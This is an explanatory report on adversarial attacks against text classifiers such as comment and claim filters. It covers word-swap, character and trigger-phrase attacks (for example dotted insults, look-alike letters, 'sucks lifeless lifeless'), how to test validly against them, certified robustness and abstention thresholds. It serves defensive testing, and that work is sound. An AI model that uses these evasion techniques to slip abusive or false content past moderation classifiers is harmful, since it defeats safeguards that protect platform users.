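An edited text scores zero if the classifier's decision stays the same. Otherwise, its score is its similarity in meaning to the original, as estimated by a language model, multiplied by its similarity in spelling. The spelling similarity is one minus the number of character changes divided by the length of the longer text. Changing "call" to "ca||" in a text of 100 characters gives a spelling similarity of 1 − 2/100 = 0.98.

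The table shows averages over four classifiers for two of the tasks. "Changed" is the percentage of texts on which the attack changed the decision, and "meaning" is the average similarity of meaning for those texts.

| Attack | News: changed | News: meaning | News: queries | Claims: changed | Claims: meaning | Claims: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK (words) | 90 | 0.63 | 910 | 83 | 0.72 | 153 |
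| TextFooler (words) | 77 | 0.46 | 793 | 70 | 0.70 | 110 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 33 | 0.78 | 391 | 31 | 0.83 | 54 |
| SCPN (whole sentences) | 82 | 0.09 | 12 | 66 | 0.30 | 12 |

BERT-ATTACK works much like TextFooler but takes its replacements from a language model that uses the rest of the sentence as context, which is probably why it preserved the meaning better.

DeepWordBug misspells important words so that the model no longer recognises them. It preserved the meaning best but changed the fewest decisions. Replacing letters with look-alikes works in a similar way. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same, but software treats them as different characters. Converting unusual characters before scoring may undo the substitution, so it makes sense to attack the whole filter, including this clean-up step, rather than the model alone.

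Changing a single punctuation mark can reverse a classifier's decision. Przybyła and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-scoring examples that BERT-ATTACK generated against a small neural network that checks claims. Eight changed only characters. In one, replacing the comma after an actor's name with a question mark reversed the network's decision.

SCPN paraphrases the whole text without using the classifier's scores, so it needs only about 12 queries. It changed many of the classifier's decisions, but mostly by destroying the content, and its overall score on news was 0.00. SCPN dates from 2018 and current language models paraphrase far better, so this result is weak evidence about sentence rewriting in general.

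A fixed trigger phrase takes even less work to use, because a single search over many texts produces a few words that anyone can put in front of any text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a student project, used gradients to find three-word triggers for a model that classifies film reviews. The model classified 91% of positive reviews correctly, but only 9% when each review began with "sucks lifeless lifeless". Putting "bad bad bad" in front of the reviews, which required no search, reduced accuracy to 38%.

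Many of these triggers are insults to the film, so a reader might agree with the model's new label. Arockiaraj and colleagues also quote a trigger from earlier work, "zoning tapping fiennes", which expresses no opinion but still changed the label of a glowing review to negative. Added text is less likely to change the correct label in a comment filter, because a comment containing an insult is still abusive with a friendly phrase in front of it.

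### Longer texts and larger models

In BODEGA, longer texts took more queries to attack. The best attacks needed from fewer than 60 to just over 100 queries for propaganda sentences and claims, but hundreds or thousands for news articles and Twitter threads. News articles were still among the easiest texts to disguise, because they repeat their message and changing a few words barely affects it. Rumours in Twitter threads were the hardest, with a best average score of 0.25. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread gives the classifier some evidence, so an attack has to change many of them.

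A small network trained from scratch was easier to fool than the three pretrained language models tested, which were BERT and Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Among the pretrained models, BERT was the hardest to fool on every task except partisan news, even though the Gemma models were usually more accurate. On the claims task, the best attack scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma.

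These results aren't enough to conclude that size makes classifiers fragile. The researchers adapted Gemma to each task with a training method that needs less compute than the one they used for BERT, which could explain some of the difference. Both Gemma versions are also small by 2026 standards. Still, a team that replaces its filter with a larger and more accurate model should run the attacks again.

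### One word is often enough

TextFooler changed two words in the invented review, but real attacks often need only one. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024; published in *Expert Systems* in 2025) reports that when an attack called CLARE succeeded on film reviews, it changed a single word about 66% of the time. The same words also kept reappearing. Inserting "online", for instance, repeatedly made a classifier mistake business news for technology news.

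Xu and colleagues therefore measured how often each word can cause a misclassification. They took the texts that a classifier labels correctly and replaced one word in each with a chosen word, trying every position. The chosen word flips a text if at least one of these replacements changes the label. A word's κ (kappa) is the share of texts it can flip, so a higher κ means a more dangerous word. The classifier's robustness, ρ (rho), is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which no replacement changes the label.

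Take an invented example with four texts and three words, where 1 means that the word flips the text.

| | "online" | "honest" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Text 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| κ | 50% | 75% | 0% |

Seven of the twelve pairs never flip, so ρ is 7/12, or about 58%. The mean κ is 125/3 percent, or about 42%, and the two add up to 100%.

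They always do. Let N be the number of texts and V the number of words, and let A(i, j) be the entry in row i and column j of such a table. The definitions are

κ(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ A(i, j)

ρ = (1/NV) Σⱼ Σᵢ (1 − A(i, j))

The double sum has NV terms, so the ones in it add up to NV and contribute exactly 1 to ρ:

ρ = 1 − (1/NV) Σⱼ Σᵢ A(i, j)

By the definition of κ, each column sum Σᵢ A(i, j) equals N·κ(j). Substituting this cancels the N:

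ρ = 1 − (1/V) Σⱼ κ(j)

The last term is the mean κ, which completes the proof.

Because ρ depends only on an average, it can be high even when the classifier is easy to attack. Xu and colleagues measured a ρ of 90.9% for a BERT model that sorts news by topic. The model's vocabulary has about 30,000 words, so about 2,700 of them can flip the classification of an average text, and an attacker needs to find only one. The most dangerous 0.1% of words, about thirty of them, could each flip as many as 39% of the news texts. For film reviews, ρ was 83.8%, and the most dangerous 0.1% of words could each flip as many as 49% of the texts.

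Neither measure accounts for meaning. Replacing "good" with "terrible" counts as a flip even if it reverses the opinion and the new label is correct. A ρ of 100% would therefore be a bad sign, because some single-word changes should change the label.

### The gradient shortcut

Measuring κ exactly is slow. A 43-word news text has 43 × 30,000, or about 1.3 million, possible replacements, and the exact calculation took 197 hours on one graphics processor for the news model alone. Xu and colleagues found a faster method that requires computing gradients.

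They blank out one position in the text and run the model once. This gives the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and a gradient for the numbers that represent the blank. The effect of putting any word there is then approximately

new log-probability ≈ old log-probability + gradient · (word − blank)

where "word" and "blank" are lists of numbers and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose, with lists of only two numbers, that the old log-probability is −0.1, the gradient is (−2, 1) and the word differs from the blank by (0.5, −0.3). The estimate is −0.1 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −1.4. The probability of the correct label would fall from about 90% to 25%, so this word is worth trying.

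The program runs the model only once for each position, 43 times for the news text, and then uses simple arithmetic to estimate the effect of all 30,000 words. It sorts the replacements by these estimates and tests the most promising ones on the real classifier. After a set number of failures in a row, it switches to words that have already flipped the classification of many other texts with the same label.

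The program counts a flip only if the classifier confirms it, so errors in the estimates can't create false flips. They can cause the program to miss real ones, which makes κ too low and ρ too high. For the news model, the shortcut gave a ρ of 91.5%, close to the exact 90.9%. For film reviews, it gave 86.4% instead of 83.8%.

### The attack and its success rates

SP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues built on this, uses only the 50 words with the highest κ. It tries them at different positions in a text, collects up to 50 versions that the classifier mislabels and picks the one that best combines fluency with similarity to the original. Computing κ requires access to the model, but an insider could leak the 50 words to people without access, who could then use them.

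The table compares SP-Attack with three other attacks on BERT. CLARE and BAE both use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, and both can insert words as well as replace them. An attack counted as successful only if the edited text scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | News: success rate | News: successes changing one word | Film reviews: success rate | Film reviews: successes changing one word |
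|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2 | 17.0 | 72.4 | 49.2 |
| BAE | 19.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 66.6 |
| CLARE | 84.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 66.2 |
| SP-Attack | 82.7 | 100 | 93.5 | 100 |

CLARE did slightly better than SP-Attack on news, and SP-Attack did slightly better on film reviews. SP-Attack was tested on two kinds of model and four datasets. In four of these eight comparisons, it beat every attack that could change several words. Its success rate was at least 73% in all eight. Against a BERT hate-speech classifier with 94.5% accuracy, it succeeded on 92.1% of the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

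TextFooler's 72.4% success rate is well below the 99.4% it achieved on film reviews in the study by Mozes and colleagues, but the reviews, models and similarity requirements all differed. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the constraints are stated with it.

### Retraining on single-word changes

Xu and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on texts with one word changed, keeping the original labels. For half of each batch, they used gradients to find the replacement most likely to cause a mistake. The other half mixed unchanged texts, texts with a random replacement, and texts with a replacement typical of a different label. The table gives the results for BERT, in percent, with ρ measured on test texts.

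| Dataset | Accuracy: before → after | ρ: before → after | SP-Attack success: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.7 → 94.3 | 90.1 → 94.1 | 82.7 → 33.7 |
| Film reviews | 87.7 → 87.5 | 77.2 → 83.1 | 93.5 → 61.8 |
| Short film-review phrases | 80.6 → 79.3 | 76.6 → 80.5 | 82.1 → 68.8 |
| Hate speech | 94.5 → 93.7 | 71.4 → 92.5 | 92.1 → 64.4 |

Retraining lowered the attack's success rate by 30.4 percentage points on average and hardly changed accuracy. For distilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average fall was 21.2 points, but there was no fall on film reviews. Retraining also lowered the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, which change several words, in 20 of 24 comparisons.

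These gains are useful, but a single word can still fool the hate-speech filter on 64% of the texts it would otherwise get right, so it remains easy to evade. The method may also have made the model obstinate, like those that Chen and colleagues studied. On the film reviews used for training, ρ rose to 99.8%, so almost no single word could change the model's decision, even though some words should. A team that uses this method should therefore also run a contrast set.

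### How many queries an attack needs

Queries use a developer's computing time. They can also expose an outside attacker, because a service can limit or block an account that submits dozens of versions of one text. Some recent attacks therefore do most of their computation before querying the classifier.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a dictionary of word swaps for attacking sentiment models. They ran a modified TextFooler on film reviews and recorded which swaps helped change the label. Swaps scored higher if they worked often and greatly reduced the model's confidence, and lower if they altered the meaning. The attack applies the highest-scoring swaps to a new review until the label changes, then undoes any that weren't necessary.

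The dictionary has separate lists for positive and negative reviews, and the two hardly overlap. Changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can flip the classification of a positive review to negative, but the reverse swap doesn't reliably flip a negative review to positive.

Enhos and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 film reviews and a BERT model.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
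| SememePSO | 100.0 | 104,624 |
| PWWS | 97.4 | 1,439 |
| TextFooler | 99.0 | 107 |
| E2A | 99.4 | 39 |
| Dictionary from the same model | 99.7 | 27 |
| Dictionary from a similar model | 99.3 | 30 |

The last row matters most for security because an attacker can prepare that dictionary without querying the target. The query counts for both dictionaries exclude this preparation and the 2,000 practice attacks that refined the scores. For the dictionary from the same model, the practice attacks probably took more than 50,000 queries and reduced the average count only from 29.1 to 27.5. The BERT model was trained on only 1,000 reviews, so it may have been easier to fool than a commercial one.

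Query counts aren't comparable across studies. TextFooler averaged 107 queries here, 515 in the study by Mozes and colleagues and 793 on the news articles in BODEGA. But how the methods rank by query count within each study is informative, and it suggests that a site shouldn't rely on limiting queries. A limit slows a new search but does little against people who share a dictionary, a list of 50 words or a trigger phrase.

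### Search by evolution

A greedy search can get stuck after a poor early choice. A genetic algorithm keeps many edited versions of a text at once and combines them. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, a genetic algorithm built with TextAttack.

The search starts with a set of copies of the text, each with up to five words replaced. The program picks pairs of copies as parents, favoring those that come closer to fooling the classifier. Each replacement in either parent has a 50% chance of passing to their offspring. The program then makes one more replacement at a random place in the offspring. It finds words that fit with the four words on either side and keeps the one that moves the score furthest towards a wrong label. The process repeats until a version fools the classifier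 or the program reaches its limit.

Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, an attack designed to be fast enough to use during training. The results for BERT are below. Accuracy under attack is the percentage of all test texts that the model still labels correctly after the attack.

| Attack | Film reviews: accuracy under attack | Film reviews: words changed (%) | Film reviews: queries | News: accuracy under attack | News: words changed (%) | News: queries |
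|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | – | – | 95.1 | – | – |
| A2T | 59.8 | 12.0 | 18 | 82.9 | 7.7 | 27 |
| BAE | 36.5 | 13.7 | 63 | 81.6 | 7.3 | 123 |
| GAversary | 19.5 | 20.7 | 133 | 73.2 | 12.3 | 218 |

GAversary did the most damage, but its evolutionary search may not be the reason. It changes more words than the other attacks and has no constraint on grammar or similarity of meaning, so it can use edits that the other attacks would reject. A fair test of the search method would keep the goal, allowed edits and constraints the same.

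All three attacks also replaced names, for example swapping Melbourne for another Australian city. This may be harmless when a classifier sorts sport from business, but when it checks claims, the swap can make a true statement false.

### Turning attacks into a fixed test set

An attack run produces a list of edited texts, which a team can keep and use to test later versions of its filter. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MGTEVAL*, describe a platform that does this for classifiers that detect machine-written text. It stores each edited text with an identifier for its original and the type of attack, and it saves the settings and random seed so that others can repeat the run. For the comment filter, part of such a set might look like this:

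| Text | Original | Method | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are stupid and ignorant with no class | C17 | none | abusive |
| They are st.upid and ig.norant with no class | C17 | dots inside words | abusive |
| They are foolish and clueless with no class | C17 | synonyms | abusive |

Pairing each altered text with its original lets developers distinguish evasion from ordinary error. If a new filter misses both C17 and its dotted version, the dots did not cause the second miss. MGTEVAL therefore counts an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the original correctly. Recording how each text was altered can show developers that a new version of the filter handles dots but not synonyms.

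Li and colleagues edit only the machine-written texts, since only someone hiding machine-written text has a reason to evade the detector. A comment site testing its filter would likewise edit only the abusive comments. Li and colleagues also choose the threshold before the test and use it for both original and edited texts. If the comment site lowered its threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 just for the edited comments, the filter would catch more of them, but the test wouldn't show how many acceptable comments the lower threshold would also flag.

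MGTEVAL creates its edited texts before it tests any detector, so no detector's mistakes influence which texts go into the set. A team that saves only a search's successful results gets a set biased against the attacked model, like the messages that Dinan and colleagues collected. Saving the unsuccessful attempts too reduces this bias. The team should also rerun the attack on each new version of the model, because a filter can learn to catch every stored text and still fail on the next one a search finds.

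## Checking that test cases are valid and scoring the results

An attack program stores each altered text with the original's label, on the assumption that the edit hasn't changed the correct answer, but sometimes it has. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) quotes a review which says that a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack. But "baffling" isn't praise, and many readers would also label the altered text negative, so BERT's new prediction may be correct.

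Invalid test cases are common because the search selects edits that move the score, and few edits move a sentiment score as reliably as changing the sentiment. The similarity checks meant to prevent this only estimate similarity. If nobody removes the invalid texts, the classifier looks weaker than it is, and a better classifier that detects the change of sentiment is marked wrong for a correct answer.

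### How readers label altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, attacked classifiers of film and business reviews with nine methods that replace or insert whole words. They then asked 378 people each to label five altered and five original texts, in mixed order, as positive or negative. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the originals but only 71.86% of the altered texts. They also guessed whether a computer had altered each text. The table gives the results for five of the attacks, in percent.

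| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8 | 21.4 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| SememePSO | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 |

Guessing between two labels would be right 50% of the time, so BAE and CLARE often destroyed or reversed the sentiment. Both choose words that fit the context, and "dull" fits almost anywhere that "funny" does. CLARE's 90% success rate on film reviews, reported earlier, may therefore include many texts whose correct label had changed.

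TextFooler did much better here than in the study by Morris and colleagues, where judges rated from 1 to 5 whether an edit had preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers required. For a test set, only the label matters, and an edit can change the meaning without changing the label, as in the invented example "A cute film with a crafty script". Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English.

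The survey covered only sentiment in English texts of up to 50 words. Changing one word matters more in a short text than in a long one, so news articles might keep their labels more often.

### Two scores and a correction

Let N be the number of texts in the test, C the number that the model labels correctly before the attack, and F the number of those for which the attack finds a version that the model mislabels. Then

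attack success rate = F / C

accuracy under attack = (C − F) / N

The ordinary accuracy is C / N, so the two scores are linked:

accuracy under attack = accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

If a model correctly labels 1,000 of 1,250 test texts and an attack makes it mislabel 650 of those 1,000, the attack's success rate is 65% (650/1,000) and the model's accuracy under attack is 28% (350/1,250).

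Now suppose that readers still give the original label to 72% of the flipped texts, as in the survey. That leaves 468 flips and a success rate of 46.8%. But readers also mislabel about 11% of texts that nobody has altered, so some of the rejected flips were probably valid texts that a reader got wrong. Let v be the share of flips that are valid. If readers label valid flips as accurately as originals, and never give the original label to an invalid one, then

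0.7186 = v × 0.8878

so v is about 81%. This makes 526 flips valid and the success rate about 53%.

| Flips counted | Number | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 650 | 65.0 | 28.0 |
| Those that readers gave the original label | 468 | 46.8 | 42.6 |
| Estimate allowing for readers' errors | 526 | 52.6 | 37.9 |

The 53% is at the high end of what the survey supports, because readers sometimes give an invalid text its original label by chance. If every invalid text were so garbled that readers had to guess, v would be 56% and the success rate 37%. Having several people label each text narrows this range, since people working independently rarely make the same mistake.

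### Stricter constraints during the search

Throwing out invalid flips afterwards can miss valid adversarial examples, because TextFooler stops searching a text at the first word replacement that flips the label. Morris and colleagues instead built the stricter standard into the search. TextFooler accepts a replacement if its word vector has a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original's, where 1 is the maximum. Using people's ratings as a guide, the researchers raised this threshold to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. They called the result TFAdjusted and ran both attacks on BERT.

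| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5): TextFooler → TFAdjusted | Attack success rate (%): TextFooler → TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 |
| Business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |
| Sentence pairs, first dataset | – | 94.5 → 7.2 |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | – | 95.1 → 14.8 |

The word threshold lowered the success rate the most. On short film reviews, the success rate was 52.9% without the word threshold, 28.7% without the sentence threshold, and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

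If people still give the original label to 86% of TextFooler's texts, as the survey of readers found, invalid labels can't explain most of the fall in success rate from 86.6% to 10.6%. The strict thresholds must also have excluded many edits that changed the meaning slightly but not the label, and an abusive commenter would use those. TFAdjusted's figures are therefore a better estimate of how often near-perfect paraphrases fool BERT than of how safe BERT is.

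Holding the constraints fixed also allows a fair comparison of search methods. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of an earlier genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, 95.0% to 91.1% with TextFooler's constraints and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones. TextFooler's higher published success rates had come from looser constraints, though its search needed far fewer queries.

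### How benchmarks filter automatic examples

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark by running attacks on five standard language tasks and filtering the resulting texts. They attacked each of three models and kept only texts that also fooled the other two. They dropped texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words, and for whole-sentence attacks they kept the texts most similar to the originals. Five trained crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the set only if at least four chose the original label. On the sentiment task, the average attack success rate was 63.48% before filtering and 6.47% after.

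In Wang and colleagues' breakdown, a third to a half of the automatic examples that people checked were valid. Automatic filters had already removed between 60% and 80% of the examples because they didn't fool the other models or changed too many words, and neither fault makes a label wrong. Of the examples that reached the crowd workers, roughly 30–40% failed because the workers disagreed and 20–30% because the label had changed. These figures don't support the paper's summary that around 90% of automatic examples change the meaning or mislead people.

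Limiting the number of changed words may not preserve the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers gave the original label. But Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, found that heavier changes mostly made texts less valid. In their check of three attacks, people accepted only 20% to 31.5% of the texts, but they also counted a changed meaning as a fault. One word can reverse a short review, so people still need to check the texts even when there is a word limit.

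Automatic checks have another weakness when they are part of the attack, because the search will exploit any gap in them. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing model to fool sentiment classifiers and gave it no reward for a paraphrase that failed a check. One check rejected a paraphrase if a second model estimated at least a 0.2 probability that it contradicted the original. Others measured its similarity to the original and whether it was acceptable English. The paraphrasing model could still soften a text by attaching "however" or "nonetheless" to it, so the researchers added a rule against that.

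More recent practice uses large language models for part of the checking. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) test models that return a choice or a score instead of free text, for jobs such as filtering content and routing requests. They attacked one of these models, Jev, and gave each altered text to two unrelated language models without showing them the correct answer. A text passed only if both models gave that answer. For the final set, a third model checked each altered text against the original for changed facts or intentions, and a person then decided whether to accept it.

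The label check alone reduced the attacks' combined success rate on Jev from 69.7% to 36.6%. The effect varied a lot by task. On spam detection, where Jev had to choose between labels for text messages, the rate fell only from 81.2% to 64.6%, but on choosing the more relevant of two passages, it fell from 98.0% to 20.4%. A correction measured on one task, like the 72% in the invented case, may therefore be badly wrong on another.

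Two models are much cheaper than five crowd workers, but they can make the same mistakes as the classifier being tested. If an altered text fools both the classifier and one of the checking models, it is removed from the set, even if every human reader would label it correctly. A team that copies this method should have people review a sample of the rejected texts.

### Which tests still find faults

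A valid test is of little use if every good model passes it. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2024) tried four kinds of test on more than 20 models to see which tests still revealed faults. They trained 19 of the models themselves, with sizes from 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

One study began with tests on texts that come from a new source or are deliberately difficult, and collected the combinations of training and test data used in 177 papers. In 14 combinations, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary test and lost no more than three percentage points on the new source, so these tests are of little further use for finding weaknesses. Sentiment classifiers also handled most of the difficult sets, and the best scored 95.7% on film reviews with reversed opinions. Other tasks were still hard. On one set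 of confusing question pairs, the best detector of duplicate questions scored 50.9%, about 42 points below its accuracy on the ordinary test.

All the duplicate-question models scored above 89% on held-out data, but one scored only 51% on the CheckList cases, and on seven of the 53 tests no model got more than 60% right. Larger models generally did better, though on several tests accuracy fell by ten points from one model size to the next larger one.

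Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, on contrast sets. Its accuracy on the original examples was much higher than its consistency, which was low on every dataset except film reviews. Prompting it to reason step by step didn't improve consistency on any dataset. All these models are small or old by 2026 standards, and a current one might pass tests they failed. The pattern is still useful to a team with limited time, because the tests that remained difficult were mostly those for which people had worked out what the task required.

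The last kind of test was adversarial attack, and here the researchers found more fault with the tests than with the models. They ran five attacks on models that sort news and models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They also trained a detector, a BERT model that learned to tell original texts from versions altered by TextFooler. An attack counted as successful only if it met three conditions:

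- the model mislabelled the altered text;
- the detector took the text for an original;
- the correct label had not changed, in the judgement of GPT-4, which the researchers estimate was wrong 10–20% of the time.

TextFooler's success rate against one sentence-pair model, GPT2-XL, fell from 94.9% to 6%. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which was not used to train the detector, fell by 51.5 percentage points on sentence pairs and 20.3 on news.

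These falls have two separate causes. On sentence pairs, three of the five attacks changed the correct label about 40% of the time, and BAE did so more often. The detector also caught 40% to 84% of the valid examples from attacks it had never seen, excluding BAE's. It wrongly flagged 0.83% of original news texts and 6.61% of original sentence pairs. At those rates, it would hold up about 800 to 6,500 acceptable comments a day on the invented comment site, where the filter itself produces 980 false alarms a day.

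The attacks stopped as soon as the model's label flipped and took no account of the detector, so the 6% doesn't measure how safe the model is with a detector in front of it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such attacks are too shallow a test of robustness.

### Fixed sets and fresh attacks

An attacker who knows about the detector would count a version as successful only if it got past both models, and would keep searching after the first flip. Anyone who evaluates a defence should do the same. Otherwise the result shows only that the defence stops attackers who don't know it exists. This also applies to spelling correctors, filters for odd characters and retraining. Gupta and colleagues didn't run such an attack, so we don't know how much of the lost success it would recover.

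A fixed test set has a milder form of the same weakness. Like the messages that Dinan and colleagues collected, its texts are biased against the model they fooled, so a new model may have a low failure rate because it is robust or only because it differs from that model. In *DecisionRobust*, the texts written against Jev that passed the label check succeeded on 36.6% of the cases Jev had got right, but on only 12.5% to 22.5% for five other models. Nobody had searched for weaknesses in those five, so their lower rates are not evidence that they would withstand such a search better than Jev did.

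Requiring each text to fool several models reduces this problem. ELECTRA, which was not used to build AdvGLUE, averaged 93.16 on the original tasks and 41.69 on the adversarial versions. RoBERTa averaged higher on the adversarial versions, at 50.21, even though other copies of RoBERTa were used to select the texts.

Fixed test sets can also leak into training data. Wang and colleagues kept AdvGLUE's test texts hidden so that nobody could train on them, but the texts were released with annotations on the AdvGLUE website in January 2024. Any model trained since then may have been trained on the answers. A fixed set is still good for checking that an old fault hasn't returned.

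### Proving that no listed edit works

A failed attack proves little, because a better search might have succeeded. Certified robustness works from the other side. Instead of searching for an edit that fools the model, it proves for a given text that no edit in a defined set can. For the same texts and the same set of edits,

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

where certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. If an attack leaves 60% of texts correctly labelled and the proof covers 45%, the true figure is somewhere in between.

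One method is interval bound propagation. Morris and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues used it in 2019 to guarantee robustness to a limited number of edits. For example, an invented filter scores the comment "stupid people". It represents each word by one number instead of hundreds and flags a comment if its score is above zero.

1. List the permitted replacements. "Stupid" (0.9) may become "foolish" (0.7), and "people" (0.2) may become "folks" (0.3).
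2. Turn each position into an interval that contains every permitted word. The first word, x, lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, y, between 0.2 and 0.3.
3. Work out the extremes of each value in the next layer. Suppose that a = 2x − y and b = x + y. The lowest possible a is 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, and the highest possible b is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2.
4. Carry the extremes through to the score. If the score is a − b + 0.2, it can't be lower than 1.1 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.1.

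The bound is above zero, so no permitted combination gets the comment past the filter. A real network has many more layers, but one pass through it covers every combination, even for the 20-word comment with more than 10²⁰ versions.

Adding "daft" (0.6) to the list for the first word reduces the lowest a to 0.9 and the bound on the score to −0.1, so the proof fails. The filter is still safe, because a − b equals x − 2y, and the lowest score that any real combination can reach is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.2. The method combined the lowest a, which needs "daft", with the highest b, which needs "stupid", but no comment has both words in the same position. The gap between the bound and the true lowest score tends to grow with every layer, so the method works best on small networks trained to keep the intervals narrow.

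The guarantee covers only the edits on the list, so it doesn't cover "st.upid" unless somebody listed that spelling. It also doesn't show that the listed edits preserve the label. If the list wrongly treated "stupid" and "clever" as synonyms, a filter that ignored the difference between them could still get a certificate for that list.

### Realistic edits or the worst case

Some researchers think that tests should copy what real users and evaders do, because a text that nobody would write is no threat. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected that a computer was behind 60% of the altered texts. That suspicion could make a phishing email fail, but it matters much less for an abusive comment, because the target will understand the insult even if the wording is odd. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about illegally shared documents, whose readers know that somebody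 has altered the text and don't mind.

Testing the worst case is useful because evaders adapt. A test set copied from last month's evasions contains the tricks that moderators noticed, so it leaves out the ones that worked best. But with enough attempts, almost any model fails on almost every text, and testers can't rank models when all the scores are near zero. Worst-case scores also depend heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. Roth and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 48 paraphrases worked. If each paraphrase had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one would work 62% of the time.

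RobTest, the toolkit that Chen and colleagues built, reports an average score and a worst-case score. It generates at least 100 altered versions of each text at each strength. The average score is the share of versions that the model labels correctly, and the worst-case score is the share of texts for which it labels every version correctly. For a RoBERTa sentiment model tested with random typing errors, the average was 90.1% and the worst case 35.5% at the lowest strength above zero, and 84.5% and 13.5% at the next lowest. The model is therefore fairly reliable when users make accidental typos, but an attacker who can try many versions of a text will usually find one that it mislabels.

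Neither score suits every purpose, and the choice of score is separate from the choice of edits. The comment site could use edits that abusers actually make, such as dots, look-alike letters and respelled insults, and search for the worst combination of them. It could use the average over random typing errors to estimate how the filter treats ordinary commenters. Synonym attacks, the subject of most of the research literature, would be a lower priority because abusers have easier ways to disguise an insult than replacing it with a synonym.

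## Deciding when the model should not answer

Attacks and test suites show a team how its filter fails. Once the filter is deployed, comments arrive without correct labels, so the system has to use warning signs it can compute to estimate whether each prediction is reliable. If the signs are bad enough, it can abstain and pass the comment to a fallback, such as a human moderator. Abstaining prevents some errors but also discards some correct predictions, so the team needs to know how much doubt justifies it.

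### Chow's rule

Suppose that publishing an abusive comment does 5 units of harm, removing an acceptable one does 1, and having a moderator check a comment costs 0.5. Let p be the probability that a comment is abusive. If moderators are always right, the expected costs are

publish: 5p

remove: 1 − p

review: 0.5

Review has a lower expected loss than publishing when 0.5 < 5p, that is, when p is above 0.1. It has a lower expected loss than removal when 0.5 < 1 − p, that is, when p is below 0.5. The site should therefore publish comments with p below 0.1, remove those with p above 0.5 and send the rest to a moderator. For a comment with p = 0.3, the expected loss is 1.5 for publishing, 0.7 for removal and 0.5 for review.

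For a miss costing m, a false alarm costing f and a review costing r, the same steps give

review if r/m < p < 1 − r/f

The rule takes its name from C. K. Chow, who published on character recognition in 1957. The review band disappears once r exceeds mf/(m + f), which is about 0.83 here. The band's position depends heavily on the costs. It would run from 0.5 to 0.95 if a false alarm cost 10, a miss 1 and a review 0.5, which matches the ten-to-one ratio of false alarm to miss that Fawcett assumed for email.

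Often nobody can estimate the costs confidently. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of the cost of a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver.

### The model's own confidence

The easiest warning signal to obtain is the model's top probability, which is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. If a filter with two labels scores a comment at 0.3 for abuse, the top probability is 0.7. Chow's rule works with such scores only if they are calibrated, so that about 30% of the comments scoring 0.3 are abusive. If 20% of the comments scoring 0.05 were abusive, the site would publish them at an expected cost of 1.0 each, when a review would have cost 0.5.

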